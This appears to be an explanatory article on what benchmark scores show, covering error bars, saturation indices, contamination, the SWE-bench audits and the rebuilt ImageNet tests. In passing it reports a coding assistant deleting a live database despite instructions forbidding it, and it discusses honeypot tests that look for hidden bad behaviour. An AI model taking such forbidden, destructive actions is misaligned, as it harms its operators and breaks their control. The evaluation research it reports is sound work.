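# Benchmark saturation and the gap between test scores and the behaviour of deployed AI systems in new situations

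## What does a benchmark score tell you?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems. A model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) reads each problem, writes a short answer, and earns a point if the answer exactly matches the reference answer. Its score is the share of items it gets right.

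Benchmarking depends on dividing data into a training set, the examples a model learns from, and a test set, which the model's builders are supposed to keep out of the learning. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, traces this practice to the late 1950s. Builders may use the training set however they like, he says, and models are ranked by their results on the test set. These rankings have influenced the direction of the field. In 1987, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a US defence agency's speech-to-text benchmark showed that the best AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, and the result contributed to a years-long shortage of funding. In 2012, a neural network's large lead on ImageNet,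 an image classification benchmark, set off the deep-learning boom.

### The score as an estimate

Someone who reads that a model got 450 of 500 benchmark items right usually wants to know how well it would do on a larger population of cases. It matters a great deal which population that is. The test distribution is the population of cases from which the benchmark's developers drew the items, or could have drawn them. The deployment distribution is the population of cases a system meets in actual use. Both lie within the task space, the set of all situations and requests a system could face.

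The statistics of a score concern only the test distribution. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as random draws from an unseen, infinite population of questions. The observed score s is then an estimate of what the model would get over that whole population. Sampling error is the part of the uncertainty that comes from having only n items, and its usual measure is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For items that are simply right or wrong it is

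SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

A right-or-wrong item with success probability s has variance s(1 − s). The average score on n such items, if they are independent, has variance s(1 − s)/n, and the square root of this is the standard error. For a score of 90% on 500 items, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 / 500 = 0.00018, so the standard error is 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which here is from 87.4% to 92.6%.

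This supports a prediction only about further items drawn in the same way. If the benchmark's developers drew a large new batch from the same source by the same procedure, the model should score around 87% to 93% on it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to them. The prediction concerns generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain because a different draw of items would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed items without enough evidence to show which is better on the wider population.

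The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and often they are not. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage tends to get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

A small lead on a benchmark may be due to chance. Suppose a second model scores 92% on the same 500 items, 2 points ahead of the first. If the scores came from separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, so the lead would be weak evidence that the second model is better. Comparing the models item by item gives a more precise estimate because models tend to fail the same items. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, which is still too large to rule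 out chance. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, re-analyses a public comparison of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

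Their review also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even some of their items, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Without random sampling, "drawn in the same way" has no clear meaning, and the 1.3 points describe an undefined population. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. It uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on AIME problems would not predict results on similar problems with larger numbers.

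### The test's cases and the user's cases

Users' requests do not come from the same source as a benchmark's questions. This difference between the test and deployment distributions, called distribution shift, can change a system's accuracy substantially even if the system stays the same. A hypothetical medical assistant might correctly answer 95% of cleanly worded questions but only 45% of questions with missing or ambiguous details. On a benchmark with nine clean questions for every messy one, it would score 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90%. In a clinic where half the questions are messy, it would score 70%. The benchmark's standard error does not account for this drop, because it measures only the variation from sampling questions within the nine-to-one mix.

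In that example, an evaluator who knew the clinic's mix could reweight the results and predict the 70%. Reweighting fails when the test contains no items of some kind that users bring. Coverage is the share of the deployment distribution, or of the listed kinds of task, that a test represents, and a score doesn't measure performance on anything outside that share. A case is out-of-distribution for a body of data if it is unlike the cases in that data. A request can be out-of-distribution for the test and still resemble thousands of examples in the training data.

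A benchmark score can overstate or understate how well a system will perform in deployment. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a system that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. An evaluator can expect a similar rate on other questions from that set, but real attackers and defenders do not work from the set. The paper points out that a system may do significantly better outside the test, where it can take approaches that the evaluators never tried.

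Model rankings tend to carry over to new data better than scores do. Hardt reports that the order of models on ImageNet largely held on other image datasets, including one that researchers built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, while accuracy figures did not carry over even between similar datasets. He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. Rankings can help someone choose between two models, but they are not much help in estimating how often the chosen one will fail. Hardt also warns that rankings are not as stable on today's multi-task benchmarks for language models, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top ones.

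### The task and the ability in the title

Benchmarks are usually named after an ability, but they score performance on a particular task. GSM8K, for example, consists of math word problems and is presented as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. This is separate from distribution shift. If a school's pupils asked only GSM8K-style questions, there would be no shift between the test and actual use, but the school could still be wrong to conclude that the model reasons well about mathematics in general.

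*Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford's AIMS Lab, gives the example of a "reasoning" benchmark made up only of arithmetic word problems, with no causal, analogical or spatial reasoning. Adding more arithmetic problems would narrow the error bars but still leave the missing kinds of reasoning untested. It also isn't always clear what a benchmark should cover. In Bean and colleagues' review, nearly half of the benchmarks that defined their target ability used a contested definition, and only 53.4% of all the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

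This problem gets worse as a benchmark's title gets broader. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compare benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to hold everything in the world. Its rooms are oddly assorted, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that any dataset is specific and finite, so it cannot stand for "language understanding" without further argument. They accept that such benchmarks are useful but object to the claim that they are general.

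### Capability, reliability and conduct

An average score does not fully measure any of three different properties: whether a system can do a task (capability), whether it does the task every time (reliability) and whether it behaves as intended (conduct).

Suppose two hypothetical models both score 90% on 500 items. Model A solves the same 450 items on every try and never solves the other 50. Model B has a 90% chance of solving any item on every try. They differ on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is right, and pass^k, the chance that all k are right. With eight tries, A gets 90% on both measures, while B gets almost exactly 100% on pass@8 and 43% (0.9⁸) on pass^8. A mathematician who can check each answer and ask again would want B. A company that lets the system issue refunds unattended would probably want A, once it had learned which requests to keep away from the model.

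Real results show the same pattern in a milder form. In *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks: reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were fairly consistent on any given question, and their accuracy varied more from question to question. On the logic task, their results on the same question varied more from one run to the next.

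*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this separately from accuracy. One of its twelve metrics is (2p − 1)², where p is a task's success rate over several runs. The result is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Model A above would score 1 and model B 0.64. Other metrics cover rephrased instructions, faulty tools, and whether a system's stated confidence matches its success rate. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

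A capability score is an even poorer guide to conduct. Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A higher coding score would have been no reassurance, since a good programmer is well able to delete a database. Barnett and Thiergart use "propensities" to mean the drives and objectives that determine how a system uses its capabilities, and they argue that the field lacks even a theoretical approach to measuring them. Developers do score behaviour in test scenarios, but such a score is also an estimate from a sample, and anyone who relies on it again has to generalise from the test cases to the cases met in use.

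### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model has a capability if some way of using it produces the result. One success is therefore enough to establish a capability, while a failure rules out only the ways that the evaluators tried. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound.

Their main example concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, it at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Then a project called Naptime gave the same model new scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work. The figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Reading the original 5% as a ceiling would have understated the model's ability by a factor of twenty.

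A success proves a capability only if luck and memory cannot explain it. A working exploit for an unfamiliar program easily meets this condition, but one right answer to a four-option question does not, because guessing would produce it a quarter of the time. A failure is some evidence that a model lacks a capability, and the evidence is stronger the harder and more skilfully the evaluators tried. Barnett and Thiergart claim that a failure is not strong evidence on its own, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation (the effort to draw out a model's best performance) is complete.

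For conduct, the asymmetry is reversed, which puts the evaluator at a disadvantage. One harmful act in a test shows that the system will sometimes act harmfully, but a clean record shows only that it did not do so in those scenarios. Barnett and Thiergart argue that "honeypots", tests that offer a system an apparent chance to do harm unobserved, can expose bad behaviour but cannot robustly show its absence.

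### How far to generalise

People use benchmark scores to draw conclusions about the wider world, but they disagree about how far those conclusions can go. Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at the research group Epoch AI, debated this on its podcast in May 2026. Much of their debate was about GPQA Diamond and GDPval. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that a web search will not answer. GDPval, from OpenAI, consists of self-contained tasks from a wide range of digital work, and human graders assess the results.

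Burnham argues that a model that does well on GPQA Diamond will do well on similar self-contained graduate-level science problems, and he thinks this inference is safe unless there was outright cheating. The benchmark was not built to measure how much this ability helps a working scientist. He similarly takes high GDPval scores as evidence that people can usefully delegate self-contained written tasks that take less than a day, which matches his own experience over the previous year. But he doesn't think the scores show that AI can replace the worker, who also has to find the documents and work out what the task is. He proposes building benchmarks from tasks that matter in themselves, such as unsolved mathematics problems, so that a success is valuable even if it doesn't generalise to anything else.

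Adamczewski accepts most of this but doubts that it resolves the problem, and he asks who decides what counts as a similar task. He notes that the GDPval paper presented the benchmark as something like a leading indicator of automation, and that productivity statistics had not confirmed this. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like GPQA's, he says, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than had appeared by the time models scored around 50%. He attributes this partly to naivety, but he also sees a pattern: people design a test to capture something broad, AI does very well on it, and AI's practical usefulness lags behind. He suspects that long, messy real-world work is inherently hard to turn into a test that anyone can score.

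Burnham replies that the benchmarks were not so misleading after all. Huge investment and revenue did follow, and coding agents have proved useful on many tasks that look unlike the published tests. He concedes that this may be partly because AI companies train on far more kinds of task than outsiders see. To the extent that this is right, the agents' usefulness comes from wide training and does not show that benchmark scores predict performance on unfamiliar work.

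The modest reading seems the right default, but it goes beyond what the statistics support. A science problem from a chemist's own laboratory does not come from the same source as GPQA Diamond's questions, however similar it is, so the 1.3 points in the earlier example do not apply to it. Burnham assumes that scores carry over to problems that differ only slightly from the benchmark's. That is plausible, and researchers can test it by changing the questions a little and checking whether the scores hold.

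## When is a benchmark saturated, and why does it happen so fast?

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and its scores no longer separate them. GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark that Burnham and Adamczewski argued about, has reached this point. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, gave scores for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from 92.6% to 96.0%. The benchmark has 198 questions, according to *All evaluations*, a list kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The best model therefore got about seven more questions right than the worst.

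### Measuring saturation

For a long time, "saturated" had no agreed definition. Some people used it for benchmarks on which models had reached human performance, but two models can both reach that level and still differ measurably. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the ceiling suggested by the observed results. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

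The paper also offers an index of saturation between 0 and 1. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in their scores:

1. Take the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of items n.
2. Shrink the test to an "effective" size, n_eff = n^0.5, which is the square root of n.
3. Compute the standard error of the difference, SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff ).
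4. Divide the gap by it: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
5. The index is exp(−R²).

If the five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. The paper's categories are very high saturation (0.9 and above), high (0.7 to 0.9), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), low (0.01 to 0.3) and very low (below 0.01).

Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89% on 1,000 items. The effective size is 31.6, and the standard error is √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 31.6) = 0.074, or 7.4 points. Dividing the 3-point gap by the standard error gives an R of 0.41 and an index of about 0.85, which is high.

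This result depends almost entirely on the square root. With the full 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.3 points, R is 2.29 and the index is about 0.005, which is very low. An ordinary significance test would also find the first model ahead of the fifth. For the same two scores, the index comes out as follows:

| Items in the test | Index with the square root of n | Index with n itself |
|---|---|---|
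| 100 | 0.95 (very high) | 0.59 (moderate) |
| 1,000 | 0.85 (high) | 0.005 (very low) |
| 10,000 | 0.59 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of benchmark size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with raw sizes the largest would nearly always look unsaturated. That reason is more practical than statistical. Overlapping items do reduce the information in a benchmark, but the square root is a very large correction. The tripled standard error that Miller found for DROP is equivalent to cutting its 9,622 questions to about 1,000, whereas the square root cuts them to 98.

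The paper reports that when the exponent goes from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same category. Their order from most to least saturated barely changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by saturation but poor for counting how many are saturated.

The index also has no term for nearness to the ceiling, although the definition of saturation requires it. The paper uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. Five models scoring between 29% and 32% on 1,000 items would get an index of 0.94, higher than the index for the models around 90% in the example. The paper acknowledges that high values can occur at low scores. The index therefore measures something closer to what the paper calls stagnation.

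### What 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, which they found through AI developers' own reports, highly cited papers and targeted searches. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. The paper's headline figure is therefore "nearly half", but it depends on the exponent used in the index.

Most surprisingly, the paper found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and it advises builders not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if all four had been unsaturated, that would have happened by chance about 6% of the time. The study could therefore hardly have detected any protection from private test sets, and its result is weak evidence that there is none. Artificial Analysis has moved towards secrecy, with 60% of the latest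 version of its combined index resting on private test sets or withheld answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That seems sensible given the evidence of leaked answers described below.

Age has a weaker effect than the paper's summary suggests. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. However, age was one of the two most consistent factors in a regression that considered many properties together. The other was test size, but the way the index is calculated gives larger tests lower values, as the table above shows. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, as Akhtar and colleagues say, but this follows from the formula for the standard error, and the regression adds little to it.

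Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of similar age, so expert work may delay saturation. The paper's examples include ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which it describes as unsaturated despite long exposure. The first version of ARC-AGI has since become saturated, with five models scoring between 97.5% and 98.5% in OpenAI's September figures.

Multiple-choice tests and tests with free-form answers showed no clear difference in saturation either. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

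### Why scores rise so quickly

If more than two-fifths of the youngest benchmarks are already saturated, saturation must often happen within two years. This fits GPQA, which Burnham says on Epoch AI's podcast was released at the end of 2023 and became saturated in the winter of 2025. He considers that an impressive run.

FrontierMath's hardest section went faster. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days. Its Tier 4 contains the most difficult ones. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 13% of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. These were the scores of leading models on some well-known benchmarks in the autumn of 2026:

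| Benchmark | Items | Scores | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 92.6–96.0% (six models) | September, OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 43 | 73.2–97.6% (five models) | September, OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | 57.2–65.0% (four models) | September, OpenAI |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 68%, 64% and 60% (top three) | October, Artificial Analysis |

A benchmark can apparently fall out of use before its scores reach the ceiling. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level academic questions, and HLE-Diamond is a refined selection from it. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' account of its methods, now lists both GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" evaluations.

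OpenAI describes Astra as saturating FrontierMath Tier 4. Astra is at the ceiling, so the benchmark can measure little further improvement in it. But the scores of the five models in the table span 24 points, and the index for them is low, at about 0.18, so the benchmark still separates Astra from the other models.

Benchmarks saturate quickly partly because models have improved in jumps. Burnham names three: around GPT-4, with the arrival of reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer), and recently with coding agents. Each jump put a batch of supposedly hard tasks within reach at about the same time.

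The way people build benchmarks probably makes jumps in scores look larger. Builders want a test that current models fail, so they write items just beyond what those models can do, and items written to one specification tend to be similarly difficult. Once a model learns to solve some of them, it can soon solve most.

Builders also underestimate how far models will advance while a benchmark is being built. Adamczewski designed MirrorCode to be very hard, requiring an AI system to re-create an existing program without seeing its source code. He says on Epoch AI's podcast that many tasks from the project's early phase were saturated before the benchmark's release. Models could already reproduce a program whose original code is about 16,000 lines long, which he guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks.

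Finally, developers optimise their models for the tests that others will use to judge them. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed test brings the top scores closer together, though they note that their data do not identify the cause. Such optimisation can improve the skill the test is meant to measure, or only the model's score on that test.

### The two SWE-bench audits

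SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. It uses resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of an issue and the code from before the fix, and it writes a change. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task. It kept 500 and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Soon AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models.

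Progress then slowed, with the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the remaining failures, covering 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

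The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail the description did not specify. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for things the description did not mention. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original programmer had fixed three at once.

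The audit found 82 faulty tasks, which is 59.4% of those it covered and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and those are more likely to be faulty. If those 82 were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The leading model was already close to that maximum, at 80.9%, so the slowdown was poor evidence that models were reaching the limits of their ability.

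Some models passed the faulty tests because of contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, information that seems to have come from published release notes.

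To see whether contamination was widespread, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach as it went. All three models reproduced details of some reference fixes. GPT-5.2 gave the exact change after a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the new code and its line numbers when given only a task's ID.

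This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much that raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the six-month gain in scores, but a model could have passed some of them with a good guess. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, but the evidence was enough to justify OpenAI's decision to stop reporting the scores.

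OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Its tasks were longer and more realistic. The same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could recite a complete fix. But the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI carried out another audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

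An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents then examined them by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each suspect task and counted 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it.

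As before, many of the faults were overly strict tests or requirements missing from the description. Some descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. In other tasks the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. This last fault raises scores, while the others usually lower them.

These figures imply that models passed many broken tasks. If every broken task were impossible, the highest possible score would be 72.6% on the agents' count and 65.9% on the engineers', yet the best model scored 80.3%. Lax tests explain part of the excess, but they were the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Even if the best model passed all of those, it must also have passed other broken tasks amounting to roughly 4% to 5% of the benchmark. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required or seen the answers.

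Even so, faulty tasks cannot account for the whole 57-point rise. Going from failing every broken task to passing every one would add at most 34 points, so at least 23 points came from tasks that the audit did not find broken. Unless contamination was far worse than OpenAI's probing suggested, the models had become much better at this kind of work, although a project's maintainers might still reject some of the code that passes.

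### Four explanations for a plateau

When scores level off, the models may have mastered the task. If so, they should do equally well on new items of the same kind, and a review of their remaining failures should turn up mostly bad questions. A high average doesn't establish mastery. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently within a family. Much of that drop is expected from any measure that requires success on every one of several attempts (pass^k), because even randomly distributed errors would bring 97% down to 89% over four prompts (0.97⁴).

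Contamination can produce the same high scores without the ability. One check is to compare results on items that a developer could have seen with results on items it could not. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, and that five of these were among the 20 held back. Eight problems are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results show no sign that access helped.

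Another check is to test models on material newer than their training data. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have included the older vulnerabilities, so it also built a version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain all of the difference, or even most of it.

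Faulty items can stop scores from rising while models continue to improve. OpenAI attributes the problems in both SWE-bench sets partly to their source material, which programmers wrote for one another as discussions and tests, and it hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks from scratch. Errors in FrontierMath suggest that expert authorship will not be enough. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed. Improvements in AI saturate benchmarks, but they have also made benchmarks much easier to audit.

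The fourth possibility is that the models do differ, but the test has too few questions to show it. Dropping the questions that every model gets right doesn't solve this, because it adds no information. CritPt v2, a benchmark of research-level physics, has 70 questions, and seven leading models solved 30 of them on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis now uses only the other 40, on which it reports scores of 72% for GPT-6 Astra and 61% for Claude Opus 5.5. If both models got the 30 easy questions right, they would score 84% and 78% on all 70. Dropping the easy questions nearly doubles the gap, but it also nearly doubles the standard error, so the lead is about one standard error either way.

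More detailed results can show where models differ. On HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 and Astra both score 78% on the reasoning questions, but Opus scores 58% on the knowledge questions and Astra 50%, so the difference in their totals comes entirely from knowledge. A stricter scoring rule can also separate models with similar scores. The five best models in the study by Kelly and colleagues were within two points of one another on single tries, but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on consistent success. Another option is to pool many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. It put the three leading models at 166, 164 and 162, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

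### The case that saturation is good news

Burnham thinks the worry about saturation is overdone. On Epoch AI's podcast he says that even a benchmark on which a model scores 100% on the day of its release is worth having. People may have a vague sense that models have improved, and from the result they learn one definite thing that models can now do. Akhtar and colleagues similarly hold that when a valid, well-designed benchmark measures a clearly defined ability, top scores that converge near its ceiling may be a sign of real progress.

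A saturated benchmark may still distinguish between cheaper or weaker models, since saturation depends on which models are compared. Developers can also rerun it to check that a new version has not lost an old ability.

Adamczewski is more guarded. He agrees that flawed benchmarks are much better than none, but says people would be much worse off if every benchmark were saturated, and that any team with an unsaturated one would then have something very valuable. He also thinks benchmarks may now explain less of what people want to know about AI systems. Burnham accepts that this share may be shrinking, but argues that the total amount benchmarks reveal is growing, because there is so much more for models to do. He has continued to build harder benchmarks. His *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026.

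Burnham's argument is convincing for a benchmark whose items are sound and whose answers the models have not seen. SWE-bench Verified met neither condition. It had run out of fair tasks, so anyone who took its slow climb to 80.9% at face value would have wrongly concluded that models had little room left to improve at fixing software. It took at least six engineers per task to find the problem, and few benchmarks have been checked so closely.

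## What happens when a test is rebuilt, or its questions are slightly changed?

Researchers can check whether a score holds on similar questions by rebuilding the test with the original method and giving it to the same models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost a decade, so the models might have overfitted to the test set, meaning that they had come to suit those particular images and would do worse on others of the same kind.

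For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues drew 2,000 new images from the same collection as the originals, and two of them did the labelling that students had done for the original test. For ImageNet, they gathered Flickr photographs from around the same years as the originals, paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and kept 10,000 images.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find the cause, the paper splits the change in a model's error rate L into three parts. S is the old test set and D the population behind it, and S′ and D′ are their new counterparts:

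L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of overfitting to the old images, the second is the difference between the two populations of images, and the third is sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error is about one point either way, so it can't explain an 11-point drop. The remaining explanations are overfitting or a difference between the populations.

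A single model's results can't separate these two, but a long series of models can. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Instead, the new accuracies followed straight lines with slopes above 1:

- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7
- ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Based on the line fitted to the CIFAR-10 results, models that scored 90% and 95% on the old test would score about 79% and 88% on the new one, so the better model's lead would grow from 5 points to 8.5. The order of the models hardly changed on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting was unlikely to explain the lower scores. They studied tuning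 against test images that weren't in the training data, so their results don't rule out contamination in language models.

### Why the same recipe gave harder images

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop in ImageNet accuracy to a flaw in how the test was rebuilt. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the new images to the old ones on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that an image fits its label. They estimated this share from about ten workers per image, so the estimates were noisy.

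Noise of this kind biases the comparison. Suppose seven of ten workers approve a picture. The Flickr pool contained many doubtful pictures, so a Flickr picture with seven approvals was often a worse one that got more approvals than usual by chance. An ImageNet picture with seven approvals had already survived an earlier selection, so it was more often a good one that got fewer than usual by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but they are still fair.

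They then had 40 workers look at each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the two sets were supposed to match. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as it should if their explanation is right.

How much of the drop this explains depends on the correction. Simple reweighting with the new measurements cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7, but some of the same bias remained. A standard statistical correction cut the gap to 4.6 points, and a full model of the noise cut it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By the last estimate, probably the best of the three, the flaw accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70%. The slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01.

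The remaining 3.6 points could come from other differences between the images or from some overfitting. Either way, image classifiers look much less brittle than they did in 2019. The difficulty of a test seems more sensitive to how the test is built, since a careful team followed a well-documented recipe and still missed the original difficulty by about 8 points. Engstrom and colleagues did not study the CIFAR-10 drop, which may have a different cause.

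### Accuracy on the line

The straight lines turned out to be common. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller (not the Miller of the error-bar formulas), Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They tested each model on new cases from the same source as its training data, and then on out-of-distribution cases.

They plotted the two accuracies on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The scale spreads out scores near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point is harder to get. R² is the share of the variation in the second accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

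| Training data and ordinary test | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, different image source | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
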